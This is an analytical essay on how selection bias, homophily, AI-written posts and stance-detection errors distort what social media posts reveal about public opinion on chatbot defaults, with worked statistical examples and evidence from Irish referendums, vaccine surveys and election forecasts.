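How a platform ranks posts matters more if an engineer trains a model on likes, because only people who see a post can like it. Participants in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment that reordered social media feeds, saw 196 million items in six months and wrote 1.2 million, or about one for every 160 they saw. The new rankings reduced the gap between participants' feelings about their own party and the opposing one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The change was small, but it suggests that ranking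 can affect what people think as well as which opinions they see.

### Bots and paid posters

Some accounts don't represent a member of the public. To find automated accounts, Miyazaki and colleagues used Botometer, a program that scores accounts from 0 to 1 by how much they resemble bots. Checking every user would have cost too much, so they checked only the 127,547 who had more than five tweets in the data. Using a threshold of 0.43, they classed 13,315 of these accounts, or 10.4%, as bots. These accounts had written about 66 tweets each, compared with about three for the users who remained in the final data. Removing them took out 872,893 tweets, or 17% of the original collection.

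The 10.4% is not a general rate for Twitter, because the same threshold flagged 31% of the accounts the researchers checked in two other collections, a random sample of English tweets and a set with AI hashtags. A different threshold would have given different figures. A person who tweets about AI all day may also look automated. Kim and Noh looked for repetitive commenting on the Korean news site and found only a small number of users who behaved like bots.

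Paid posters and foreigners posing as locals are harder to detect than bots because real people may write their posts. If a company paid 20 people to praise its chatbot, a program that looks for automation might flag none of them. A low bot count is therefore weak evidence that the remaining accounts are sincere.

### Posts written by AI

Ordinary people also use chatbots to write their posts. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) studied 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026. They cite an estimate that AI generated more than 40% of long posts on the site. They scored each post from 0 to 1 with EditLens, an openly available detector that estimates how heavily AI wrote or edited a text. These posts scored much higher than posts from 2012 to 2022.

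An AI-written post can still express its author's opinion. If a bus driver asks a chatbot to polish her complaint, the post keeps her stance but takes much of its tone from the chatbot, which makes her sentiment score less reliable. The effect on average tone may be small. Wu and colleagues found that AI-assisted posts were only marginally less positive than the same author's other posts.

AI writing is probably more common on some subjects than on others. The LinkedIn authors who relied on AI most wrote less about politics than those who relied on it least (1.6% of their posts against 5.9%) and more about science and technology (16.6% against 13.1%). AI writing may therefore affect posts about AI more than posts about a referendum.

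LinkedIn may also be a poor guide to other sites. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release with posts from 2024 and 2025. The share of posts written by AI rose two to three percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities, but they found no such difference in comments. This doesn't show what share of all Reddit posts AI wrote.

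Detectors also struggle with short texts. Wu and colleagues excluded posts of fewer than 50 words, and Ibrahim and Zaki excluded those under 200 characters. A standard tweet has at most 280 characters and rarely reaches 50 words, which makes much of what people write on X too short to check reliably.

Even a fairly accurate detector can badly overstate the share of AI-written posts when the true share is low. Suppose AI wrote 5% of posts, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of human posts. It will flag 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14% of all posts, nearly three times the true share. Ibrahim and Zaki reduced this problem by measuring changes over time, so that constant errors cancel out. Their method would still give wrong results if the kind of people writing in a community changed.

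They also note that detectors are biased against non-native writers of English. This bias could partly explain why Wu and colleagues found higher average scores in Pakistan and India than in the United States and Britain. A developer who deleted every post that looked AI-written might then delete genuine opinions from some countries more often than from others.

AI-written posts could also create a loop in which a model influences the evidence its developer uses to set its values. Suppose 30% of the public wants chatbots to give health advice without being asked, and human-written posts reflect this. Suppose also that AI writes 40% of the posts on the subject, all favouring the practice because it is the model's default. Then 58% of all posts will favour it (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 100%). A developer who follows this apparent majority will keep the default, the model will keep producing favourable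 posts, and the next count will show the same majority.

Training on likes could strengthen the loop slightly. Wu and colleagues found that when a post scored 0.1 higher for AI writing than the same author's other posts, it received about 1.5% more reactions and comments, largely because it was longer and less likely to contain a link.

None of these studies measured such a loop. The example also assumes that every AI-written post repeats the model's view, which is extreme because people usually tell a chatbot what they want to argue. But with these numbers, the false majority still appears if more than 80% of those posts repeat the model's view.

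## How far can selection and homophily push an estimate?

In the Irish marriage debate, 92% of the hand-checked Twitter users who took a side supported "yes", compared with 62% of voters. A developer who relies on posts needs to know how often to expect errors that large, and whether collecting more posts would reduce them.

### Why more posts don't help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the gap between the average in a set of data and the average in the population:

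error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the number of people in the population and n is the number in the data. For a yes-or-no question, the error is the share of supporters in the data minus their share in the population.

The first term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between holding the view and appearing in the data. It is positive if people who hold the view are more likely than others to appear, and negative if they are less likely. The middle term depends on the fraction of the population the data cover, and falls to 0 when they cover everyone. The last term, σ, measures how divided the population is. If a share p holds the view, σ = √(p(1 − p)), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.5 when people split evenly.

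The formula is a rearrangement of the definition of the error, so it holds however the data were collected. It assumes that the data record each person's view correctly, so software that misreads posts adds a further error.

In a simple random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, and its typical size is 1/√(N − 1), or 0.001 for a population of a million. Correlations that would seem negligible in most research are therefore large by comparison.

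The town council's plan to ban cars shows how the terms interact. Suppose 40% of the town's 10,000 adults support the ban, and 6% of supporters and 2% of the others post about it. Then 240 supporters and 120 others post, so supporters make up 67% of the posters, an error of 27 percentage points. The middle term is √(9,640/360) ≈ 5.2, σ is 0.49, and ρ is about 0.11.

If the argument intensifies and everyone becomes twice as likely to post, the data cover 720 people and the middle term falls to 3.6. But ρ rises to 0.15, which exactly cancels the improvement, and supporters still make up 67% of the posters. If every supporter and a third of the others posted, the data would cover 60% of the town, but the error would be the same. More posts reduce the error only if they come disproportionately from the under-represented side.

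The effective sample size expresses such errors as the size of a simple random sample that would be expected to err as much as the data. When the data cover a small part of the population, it is roughly σ² divided by the squared error. For the town it is 0.24/0.267², so the posters give an estimate about as accurate as one from three randomly chosen residents, whether there are 360 posters or 720. Survey researchers often use the same name for an older figure, which, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains, accounts for the extra random error that unequal weights cause but not for any remaining selection bias.

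Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election. In a large election survey, ρ for Donald Trump's supporters was about −0.005, meaning they were very slightly less likely to be in the data. Meng then imagined pooling enough polls to cover 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With the same ρ, the pooled data would have been as accurate as a simple random sample of 400. An analyst who ignored the selection would have quoted a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point, when the correct margin was about five points.

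The same thing happened in 2024. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined the unweighted answers from a survey of 60,000 Americans. For estimating Trump's share of the vote, the Texas sample of 4,222 people was about as accurate as a random sample of 19, and the Vermont sample of 85 was about as accurate as a random sample of 12. Some of the error arose because the samples included nonvoters, but Trump's voters were still under-represented among confirmed voters.

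Both researchers could calculate ρ only because an election had revealed the true answer. A developer can't estimate ρ by studying the posts more closely, because the posts come only from people who post and contain no direct information about how they differ from people who don't.

### A survey of 250,000 people a week

Survey estimates can be checked against official records as well as election results. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American health authorities counted vaccinations while several surveys asked people whether they had been vaccinated. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*.

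The largest survey, which Carnegie Mellon University ran with Facebook, received about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with at least one vaccine dose by 17 percentage points. Its effective sample size for estimating that share was below 10 in April. A much smaller survey by the polling company Ipsos and the news site Axios had about 1,000 responses per round. Its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Ipsos recruited its panel through randomly chosen postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none.

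The Facebook survey had an advantage over a collection of posts because it invited a random sample of active users and asked them all the same question. Even so, people's choice of whether to answer was enough to produce a large error. People who post about chatbots choose whether to post and also what to post about.

Careful recruitment doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found that the Indian version of the Facebook survey, with 25,000 responses a week, was typically only as accurate as a random sample of about two people. A telephone survey of 2,700 people that used probability sampling was only as accurate as a random sample of about nine. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) compared 34 German surveys with the official vaccination rate among people aged 18 to 59. In 29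 of them the error was too large to be explained by chance, and the median error was 9.8 percentage points. A developer who used a survey instead of posts would still need to check its accuracy.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, objected in *Big data, big problems* to an early version of the American comparison. They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination, but pointed out that they had built it to detect trends and compare places. They calculated that ranking the 50 states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did would have required a random sample of nearly 4,000 people in late March 2021 and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. They also objected that a ρ calculated from the total error mixes selection with other problems, such as people misreporting whether they had been vaccinated.

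Their point about rankings is good, and Yang and colleagues also found larger effective sample sizes for differences between groups and between dates than for overall rates. Subtracting one figure from another largely cancels a bias they share.

The evidence on trends is weaker. Reinhart and Tibshirani report that in nearly every state the survey's weekly figures rose and fell in much the same order as the official ones. But the share of people who have had at least one dose can hardly fall, so any survey whose figures kept rising would have done well on this test. Bradley and colleagues found that the survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 points in May, so it overstated how fast vaccination was spreading, much as posts on X overstated the swing between the American parties.

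### What the Irish votes imply

In the marriage study, cluster sizes suggested that "yes" voters were six to seven times as likely as "no" voters to be in the analysed group. The hand-checked users split 303 "yes" to 26 "no", while the votes split 1,201,607 to 734,300, which makes "yes" supporters 7.1 times as likely to be included.

The error was 30 percentage points. With 62% support, σ² is 0.235, so the effective sample size is 0.235/0.300², or about 2.6 people. If n is the 1,823 users in the three clusters and N is the 1.94 million people who cast valid votes, ρ is only about 0.019.

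For the abortion referendum, the same ratio was about three. The "yes" share was 86% in the two communities and 66% in the vote, which gives an effective sample size of about 5.5 people and a ρ of about 0.017.

These figures measure the size of one error in each case, so the tweets may still have been more informative than a handful of voters for some purposes. The tweets pointed to the right winner both times, whereas a poll of three random voters would have picked the wrong winner of the marriage referendum about a third of the time. But an equally strong skew towards "no" would have put estimated support for same-sex marriage at 19%.

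Some of the users were probably not voters, as they may have lived abroad or been too young, so comparing them with the electorate is not entirely fair. But this is unlikely to explain most of the gap in the marriage study. The remaining users would match the result only if about 260 of the 303 "yes" supporters, and none of the 26 "no" supporters, were non-voters. The vote is also an imperfect measure of public opinion, since nearly 40% of the electorate didn't take part.

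The 2018 figure is also weaker because an algorithm assigned most users to a side. Pena and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 90.9%. If the algorithm classified 90.9% of each side's supporters correctly, the true share of "yes" supporters among these users was about 95%, and the effective sample size was about three. If most of its errors were "no" supporters labelled "yes", the true share was lower than 86% and the gap was smaller. The collection also ran until two days after the vote, so some tweets may have been reactions to the result.

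A developer could use the Irish ratios as a rough guide to how wrong a count of posters might be. The table shows what share of posters would seem to support a proposal if supporters were 1.5, three or seven times as likely as opponents to appear in the count.

| True support | 1.5 times as likely | 3 times as likely | 7 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 25% | 44% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 64% |
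| 40% | 50% | 67% | 82% |
| 60% | 69% | 82% | 91% |

If supporters of a view are k times as likely to appear as opponents, they will look like a majority whenever their true share is above 1/(1 + k). That threshold is a quarter of the public with the 2018 ratio and an eighth with the 2015 ratio.

The developer won't know which side is over-represented, either. Suppose 80% of posters want chatbots to stop giving unrequested health advice. If either side could be up to seven times as likely as the other to appear in the sample, public support could be anywhere from 36% to 97%.

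### When homophily matters

Homophily does not bias a true random sample. If the council draws 1,000 names at random from the town's register and everyone answers, it doesn't matter that cyclists are mostly friends with other cyclists, because having cyclist friends doesn't make a cyclist more likely to be drawn.

The result becomes less precise if people enter the data in groups. Suppose a developer picks ten online communities at random from a very large number of similar size, and then reads posts by 200 random members of each. People in the same community tend to agree, so the 200th member adds much less information than the first. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

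design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of people from each cluster, and r measures how alike the members of a cluster are, from 0 if they are no more alike than strangers to 1 if they all hold the same view. If r is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.5, or 100.5. Dividing 2,000 by this gives an effective sample size of about 20. The standard error for an evenly split question is then about 11 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for 2,000 people drawn individually.

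Reading more members of the same ten communities would hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed 10/0.5, or 20. Reading 20 members from each of 100 communities would take the same effort and raise it to about 190. So a developer who wants precision should read across many communities. The correlations in the Irish studies can't be used as r, because they describe the tone of messages between users, while r describes agreement within groups a researcher has sampled.

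So far the estimate is imprecise but not biased, because every community had the same chance of selection. Homophily contributes to bias when some groups are more likely to be selected than others, which often happens when researchers collect data by following links.

Suppose a researcher in the town starts with a supporter of the car ban, picks one of that person's contacts at random, then one of that contact's contacts, and so on. Everyone has the same number of contacts. Without homophily, 40% of anyone's contacts would be supporters, and the first step would already be unbiased. But if supporters make up 85% of supporters' contacts and only 10% of opponents' contacts, the chance of reaching a supporter is 85% after one step, 74% after two and 54% after five. It doesn't fall below half until the seventh step. Starting with an opponent would underrepresent supporters instead.

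Hashtags can have a similar effect, since like-minded people often share them. To find opponents of repeal in 2018, Pena and colleagues began with #retainthe8th, which was not among the 15 most common hashtags in the final data. The popular hashtag among opponents was #savethe8th, which appeared 42,204 times. If they had not added it to the search, they would probably have missed many more "no" supporters.

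Homophily can bias a sample even when the same filter applies to every user. Both Irish studies kept only users who had exchanged mentions with somebody. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 "yes" users and 200 "no" users talk only to their own side, and any two users on the same side have a 0.1% chance of mentioning each other. A "yes" user has 999 possible partners and a 63% chance of finding at least one, while a "no" user has 199 and an 18% chance. The filter would keep about 632 "yes" users and 36 "no" users, turning a ratio of five to one into more than 17 to one. If people were equally likely to talk to either side, the ratio would stay at five to one.

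The real effect was probably weaker, because the two sides talked to each other. In the 2018 network, the "no" community sent 4,955 links to the "yes" community and 5,165 to its own members. But those counts include only users who passed the filter, so they don't show how many users it removed.

### How users misjudge the majority

Homophily misleads the people in a network as well as those who study it. With the same figures for contacts, a typical supporter of the car ban sees 85% support among friends and a typical opponent sees 10%, while the true figure is 40%. Supporters wrongly believe they are in the majority, and opponents greatly overestimate their own numbers. If people mostly had contacts on the other side, each side would underestimate its own numbers.

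In this example the errors cancel across the town. The average of what people see is 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 10% = 40%. This depends on everyone having the same number of contacts, but a few social-media accounts have far more followers than the rest.

Suppose 100 residents use a site and only ten of them support the ban, but those ten are popular. Each of the other 90 follows five accounts, three of which belong to supporters. All 90 therefore see 60% support for a view that 10% of users hold. This is called the majority illusion, and it can occur without homophily as long as people with the minority view have enough followers. Popular accounts don't always create this illusion, as the study of French X users showed.

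Posts about what other people think are especially unreliable for a developer. If someone writes that everybody hates a chatbot's new personality, the post is decent evidence that the writer hates it, but weaker evidence that others do. Even a thousand such posts might all come from people who follow the same few critics.

### Do people who feel outnumbered fall silent?

Mistaken beliefs about the majority could also affect who posts. According to the spiral of silence hypothesis, people who think they are in the minority keep quiet because they fear disapproval. Their view then looks even less common, so more of them keep quiet.

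A simple model shows how quickly this could distort the data. Suppose 55% of people hold a view, and the first week's posts reflect this. After that, each person's chance of posting is proportional to their side's share of the previous week's posts. The apparent majority grows to 60% in the second week, 65% in the third and 77% in the sixth. A developer tracking the posts would report a large shift in opinion, although nobody had changed their mind. Real people are unlikely to respond so mechanically, and the evidence that they respond this way at all is mixed.

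The hypothesis would predict the absence of a Passive No cluster in the marriage study, but the other explanations that O'Sullivan and colleagues offer would also account for it. The "no" supporters who did appear tweeted more than the Passive Yes users. In 2018 the two communities were about equally active per person, but "no" members had about 11 links each to the other side on average, while "yes" members had fewer than one. These "no" supporters may have been the committed few who speak up whatever others think, and data on people who posted cannot show how many others decided not to.

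Homophily also weakens the hypothesis. An opponent of same-sex marriage whose contacts were mostly other opponents might not have felt outnumbered. The pressure to stay silent would fall mainly on people with many contacts who disagreed with them.

The drop in posting by Democrats on X between 2020 and 2024 fits the idea better. But the site's owner and rules also changed in those years, and some Democrats may have stopped posting out of protest or boredom.

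Election surveys offer a rough test. One explanation for the 2016 polling errors is that "shy" Trump supporters didn't want to admit their choice. If people kept quiet because they were outnumbered locally, the surveys should have underestimated Trump mainly in Democratic states. Chooi found that the 2024 survey underestimated Trump's share in every state, including the safely Republican ones. This counts against a spiral driven by local majorities, although Trump supporters might have judged public opinion from national news. The comparison with social media is also imperfect, because answering an anonymous survey carries less social risk than posting under one's own name.

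Researchers could test the hypothesis better by privately asking a random sample of people what they think, what they believe most others think, and whether they have posted about it. They could then compare people who hold the same view equally strongly but disagree about how popular it is. If those who felt outnumbered posted less, that would support the hypothesis, though people who rarely post might judge the majority differently for other reasons. An experiment that gave some participants accurate figures about public opinion and measured whether they then posted more would better show whether feeling outnumbered causes people to post less.

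## Does the tone of a post show what its author wants?

Even if every adult in the country posted about chatbots, a developer would still have to work out what they wanted, and the easiest methods start from the tone of their posts.

### Tone, stance, preference and value

Suppose a company is considering a new default in which its chatbot suggests seeing a doctor whenever a user mentions a symptom. One user writes, "Third time this week the stupid bot has nagged me about my rash. Went to the doctor. Shingles. Fine, keep nagging." A word list would probably score this post as negative because of "stupid" and "nagged", but its author favours the default.

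Another user writes, "I'm against these doctor reminders. I'm an adult." He clearly opposes the reminders, but his post doesn't show which of the options available to the company he would prefer. He would presumably choose a chatbot that says nothing about doctors over one that reminds him. If the company's only other option is a chatbot that refuses to discuss symptoms, however, he may prefer the reminders.

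A third user compares two answers and writes, "Much prefer the one without the doctor bit." Her comment expresses a preference, but it doesn't reveal her considered values, the goals she would still endorse after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. She may value independence, or she may just like short answers and would change her mind if she learned that the reminder had led some people to go to hospital in time. The difference matters when the developer makes other decisions, such as whether to include warnings about risky investments. If she values independence, she may object to any warning, but if she only wants brevity, she may accept a five-word one.

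### When both sides are angry

In political arguments, the tone of a post often doesn't show its author's stance. In 2018, while the US Senate considered Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court, people on both sides wrote mostly negative tweets, and the anger in a tweet was almost no help in telling which side its author was on. Many supporters were angry about the delay and about accusations they didn't believe. Opponents were angry that a man accused of sexual assault might join the Court.

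Better software doesn't solve this if it measures the wrong thing. *Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025) compared several methods on tweets that ordinary users wrote about Joe Biden and Donald Trump around the 2020 election. Two people had scored each tweet from −1 to 1 for its stance towards each candidate it mentioned. On tweets that mentioned both men, scores from VADER, a popular word list, correlated at about −0.1 with stance towards Biden, statistically indistinguishable from zero. VADER gives a whole tweet one score, so it can't be right about both candidates when the author praises one and insults the other.

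The language model GPT-4o did much better, with a correlation of about 0.78, when the researchers asked it for a tweet's stance towards a named candidate. It did worse when they asked for the tweet's sentiment, particularly if the tweet mentioned both candidates. A developer should therefore ask a model for a post's stance on a specific proposal, even if the model is good at judging tone.

### Comparing tweets with their authors' survey answers

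The stance a reader sees in a post may still differ from the one its author holds. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) tested this in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* by comparing people's tweets with their own survey answers.

The answers came from an American online survey that ran in repeated rounds from April 2020. When asked for their Twitter usernames, 14% of respondents gave them. For each of four subjects (Trump, lockdowns, face masks and COVID-19 vaccines), the researchers grouped users by their survey stance and by how often they tweeted about the subject. They took one tweet from each of up to 40 users per group, for a total of 1,372 tweets by 1,129 people.

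Five of the researchers then judged whether each tweet's author was for, against or neutral. Two people read each tweet and recorded how confident they were, and a third settled disagreements. When the researchers compared these labels with the survey, they left out tweets for which either reader had no confidence at all.

Among people who had taken a clear side, readers almost always correctly labelled opponents of Trump, supporters of masks and vaccines, and people on both sides of the lockdown question. Recall, the share of each group that readers labelled correctly, was high.

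Readers did worse with some other groups. About 30% of the authors they labelled pro-mask or pro-vaccine had given the opposite answer in the survey, not counting those who were neutral. About 25% of those labelled anti-Trump had said they supported him.

These percentages depend on the sample, which deliberately included many people with minority views. If it contained equal numbers of mask supporters and opponents, and readers recognised every supporter, they must have mistaken about 43% of the opponents for supporters (0.3/0.7). In an ordinary sample with few opponents, a larger share of the pro-mask labels would be correct, but readers would still mistake the same share of opponents for supporters.

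### How neutral people disappear

Readers identified almost none of the people who were neutral in the survey, with recall near 0% on all four subjects. They were hardly ever confident that an author held a middle position, and they mostly used the neutral label for tweets that gave no sign of any view.

Leaving out neutral people could badly mislead a developer. In the survey answers on vaccines, 43% of the Twitter users were in favour, 14% were against and 44% were neutral. Without the neutral group, support would appear to be 75%. The same could happen with a chatbot's defaults, since many users may not care much either way.

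The disappearance is partly due to how the researchers defined neutrality. They counted people as neutral if they were "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated, so a reader who labelled such a person pro-vaccine wasn't far wrong. But a developer would still want to know whether support for a default was strong or weak, and the readers' labels didn't show this.

### Why the tweets and the answers disagreed

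Joseph and colleagues identify three causes: timing, differences in what surveys and tweets measure, and errors by both readers and survey respondents.

Timing mattered because people's views changed. Most of the survey answers about masks came from May and June 2020, but most of the tweets came later, once masks had become a partisan issue. In many of the vaccine tweets, people announced that they had been vaccinated, including some who had earlier said in the survey that they were unwilling. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because when the same person answered the survey twice, the two answers agreed much more often than a tweet and a survey answer did, even when the gap in time was similar.

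Surveys and tweets also measure different things. Survey respondents describe their own views when asked, even if they weren't thinking about the subject, whereas tweets contain only what people chose to say in public, and a stranger then has to interpret them. The researchers found that people seemed to tweet only after making up their minds, so tweets may be a poor way to track how individuals change their opinions. A developer who used posts to detect change might miss the period when people were still undecided.

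The mismatches consistently made people look more liberal than their survey answers did. Twitter's users leaned left at the time, and the researchers suggest that this may have affected which views people were willing to express there. If so, some conservatives posted selectively rather than staying silent, which gave a misleading picture of their views.

Both the respondents and the readers were sources of error. Some respondents may have given the wrong username, and readers had to guess what people thought about masks from retweets of friends selling homemade ones. Lockdowns were the hardest subject. Neither reader was very confident about 61% of the lockdown tweets, and on these the readers' agreement was only 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

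Tweets from parents were one reason for the difficulty. About 6% of the lockdown tweets mentioned homeschooling, and most of these came from parents exhausted by it. Many of these parents supported the lockdowns and recognised that they were necessary for public health, even while complaining about homeschooling.

Complaints about chatbots could be just as easy to misread. A woman who is annoyed that a chatbot won't discuss her medication may still want it to be cautious with teenagers. Her post is good evidence that caution has drawbacks, so a developer should take it seriously, but it only weakly suggests that she would vote to abolish the rule.

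### How well models read stance now

Language models can now label millions of posts, and they are usually right. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, found that GPT-5.6 matched human annotators' labels on 78.5% of 3,006 English texts, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 74.8%. On 2,584 Chinese conversations, the figures were 74.7% and 72.5%. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the models can probably do better.

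GPT-5.6 got about 655 of the Chinese conversations wrong, but it confused support with opposition in only 35 of them. The other 95% of its errors involved the neutral category, which in these data also includes off-topic texts and texts that express no view. Baseline tests for *StanceEval 2026* (2026), a competition in stance detection, show a similar pattern. The best scores were about 0.74 when the organisers graded models only on "favour" and "against", but about 0.6 when they also counted "none".

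All the models Li and colleagues tested also did worse when the target was a claim than when it was a noun phrase. GPT-5.6 scored about 78 out of 100 on noun phrases and 71 on claims. This is a problem for developers because proposals about defaults are usually claims, such as "chatbots should suggest a doctor when someone mentions a symptom".

Accuracy also depends on the instructions the model is given. *TruthStance* (Ameen, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if replies on the social network Truth Social agreed with the posts they answered. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 84% of the time with the best instructions and 71% with the worst. OpenAI's o3 ranged from 72% to 42%, and the instructions that worked best for Gemini were among the worst for o3. A developer would need to test each combination of model and instructions on posts that people had already labelled.

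The stance of some posts is much harder to identify than that of others. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, built an index of difficulty from seven features, such as whether the text names the target, whether it is indirect or ironic, and how much background knowledge it requires. GPT-4o-mini was right about 86% of the easiest tweets but only 38% of the hardest. It tended to wrongly label easier tweets as opposed to the target, and to miss stances in the hardest ones. The researchers tried 15 remedies, including extra reasoning, retrieved information and debates between models, but these often reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. The models they tested are now old, and stronger ones may handle irony better, but no model can reliably identify a stance from a text that doesn't contain enough evidence of one.

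People can correct some of the errors by reviewing the labels most likely to be wrong. In *B-CARE*, Sabbaghan and Caragea (2026) used a second model to pick out these labels. Reviewing the riskiest 20% would have caught 41% of the errors, about twice as many as reviewing a random 20%.

### Errors that better models can't remove

Accuracy in these tests means agreement with human labels, so a model with a perfect score still reproduces any errors in the labels. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about data centres, counts a post as "against" if it reports news of a rejected data centre. A journalist who shares the news would therefore count as an opponent, and so would a supporter who shares it in dismay. A more accurate model would follow this rule more closely, so it would still misclassify both.

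A more basic problem is that readers, human or machine, see only what the author wrote. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 Americans to label the emotions in their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Strangers and several language models then labelled the same 729 posts. The researchers scored these labels from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding more of the author's emotions and making fewer wrong guesses. Strangers of the same age group, gender and race as the author scored 0.32, strangers who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28, and the models scored 0.40.

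Low scores were likely with so many emotions to choose from, and people may recognise a stance more easily than they tell similar emotions apart. But the study compared readers' labels with the author's own, which tests of stance detection rarely do. If readers misunderstand authors in similar ways, a model trained to agree with those readers will learn their misunderstandings.

Readers disagree even more about values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 Americans to rate how strongly posts on X expressed each of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 values, such as tolerance, achievement and tradition. Schwartz defines values as goals that guide people across many situations. The participants rated 5,211 posts in total. All the readers of one post, which pointed out that not every disability is visible, thought it expressed concern for everyone's welfare,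 and none thought it expressed tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

On average, the correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.20. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and a person's was 0.17. Training GPT-4o on posts that people mostly agreed about raised its correlation with people's ratings to 0.29, and adjusting the predictions to each reader's habits raised it to 0.33. Epstein and colleagues warn that their measure makes agreement look low, because most posts express few values and a small difference in ratings can greatly change the ranking. But the disagreement was partly systematic, since for eight of the 19 values, how strongly readers held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post.

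The adjusted model therefore predicts what a particular reader will see in a post, which may be useful for arranging that reader's feed. It doesn't show what the post's author values, and the researchers didn't ask the authors. A developer who used such a model to learn the public's values would first have to decide whose reading of the posts to trust.

### Why "positive means yes" worked in Ireland

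Tone still worked well in the Irish studies, partly because the researchers relied little on it. O'Sullivan and colleagues also used the network and read sample accounts, and Pena and colleagues needed tone only to decide which of their two large communities was "yes".

Even a weak signal can answer a single question like that. Suppose 55% of "yes" users and 45% of "no" users write positively. Tone would then predict one user's side only slightly better than a coin toss. But in communities of 2,954 and 463 users, the 10-point gap would be about four times its standard error if the users wrote independently, so comparing the averages would almost certainly identify each community's side correctly.

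The wording of the ballots also helped. In both referendums, "yes" was a vote for change, and many supporters wrote warmly about the change they wanted. Some word lists count "yes" as positive and "no" as negative. But if the 2018 ballot had asked whether to keep the Eighth Amendment, supporters of abortion rights would have had to vote "no". If they had kept the same warm tone, the rule would have swapped the labels on the two communities, and a method with 91% balanced accuracy would have scored 9%.

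Counting positive posts as support can also fail when a proposal would ban something harmful. Suppose a company is considering banning its chatbot from giving diet advice to teenagers. Supporters of the ban may describe eating disorders in grim language, while opponents cheerfully describe learning to cook. If 60% of the people posting support the ban, but 70% of supporters write negatively and 70% of opponents write positively, a developer who counts positive posts as support will estimate support at 46% (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70%). Reading a few hundred of the posts by hand would be enough to discover that positive posts more often oppose the ban than support it.

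## How have posts fared in other votes, and can the bias be corrected?

Tweets favored the winning side in both Irish referendums but greatly overstated its share of the vote. Across the many other votes researchers have studied, posts have a worse record. Some researchers have tried to correct the bias by reweighting users, using a language model to work out who the users are, or asking people about their contacts.

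### The first forecasts

Interest in predicting elections from tweets grew rapidly after the German federal election of 2009. In *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010) analysed more than 100,000 tweets that named a party or a politician. In the journal version, *Election Forecasts With Twitter*, they report that the number of mentions each party received was enough to accurately reflect the election result. If that were generally true, forecasters could count mentions without analysing what the tweets said.

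Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen soon disputed this result, as Gayo-Avello (2012) recounts in *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter*. They found that it depended on arbitrary choices. Tumasjan and colleagues had counted only parties with seats in parliament, and a different range of dates gave different results. The critics titled their reply "Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009", after a small party popular with internet users that led in mentions but won only 2% of the vote. Tumasjan and colleagues answered that tweets should complement polls, not replace them.

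Gayo-Avello could not find a single paper that had predicted an election before it took place. He complained that researchers analysed their data afterwards, when they could choose whichever way of counting worked best, and rarely published failures. They often compared their methods with a coin toss, although predicting that the incumbent will win is usually more accurate. Many also ignored that people choose whether to tweet about politics. When Gayo-Avello tried similar methods on the 2008 US presidential election, they predicted that Barack Obama would win every state, including Texas. A second review that year, *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data*, found no strong evidence that tweets could replace polls.

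### Brexit, Italy and Catalonia

Referendums avoid some of these problems because they usually have two options and no incumbent. *Correcting public opinion trends through Bayesian data assimilation* (Hendrickx, Arcucci and colleagues, 2021) used 23 million tweets about the 2016 vote on whether Britain should leave the European Union. An earlier team had sorted the tweets with software, counting only those it assigned to one side with more than 70% confidence. That left about 2% of the tweets, with 310,932 supporting Remain and 182,553 supporting Leave.

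Remain had 63% of the tweets that took a side but lost with 48.1% of the vote, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Some of the gap may come from counting tweets instead of people. The collection also ran for a week after the vote, when disappointed Remain supporters may have tweeted more.

The tweets didn't track changes in opinion well either. The correlation between the daily Remain shares on Twitter and in the polls was about zero. Hendrickx and colleagues raised it to 0.25 by smoothing the Twitter figures and shifting them 16 days later, and they infer that opinion on Twitter changes before public opinion does. But they chose 16 days because it fitted best among delays of up to 23 days, and they acknowledge that smoothing can create spurious correlations.

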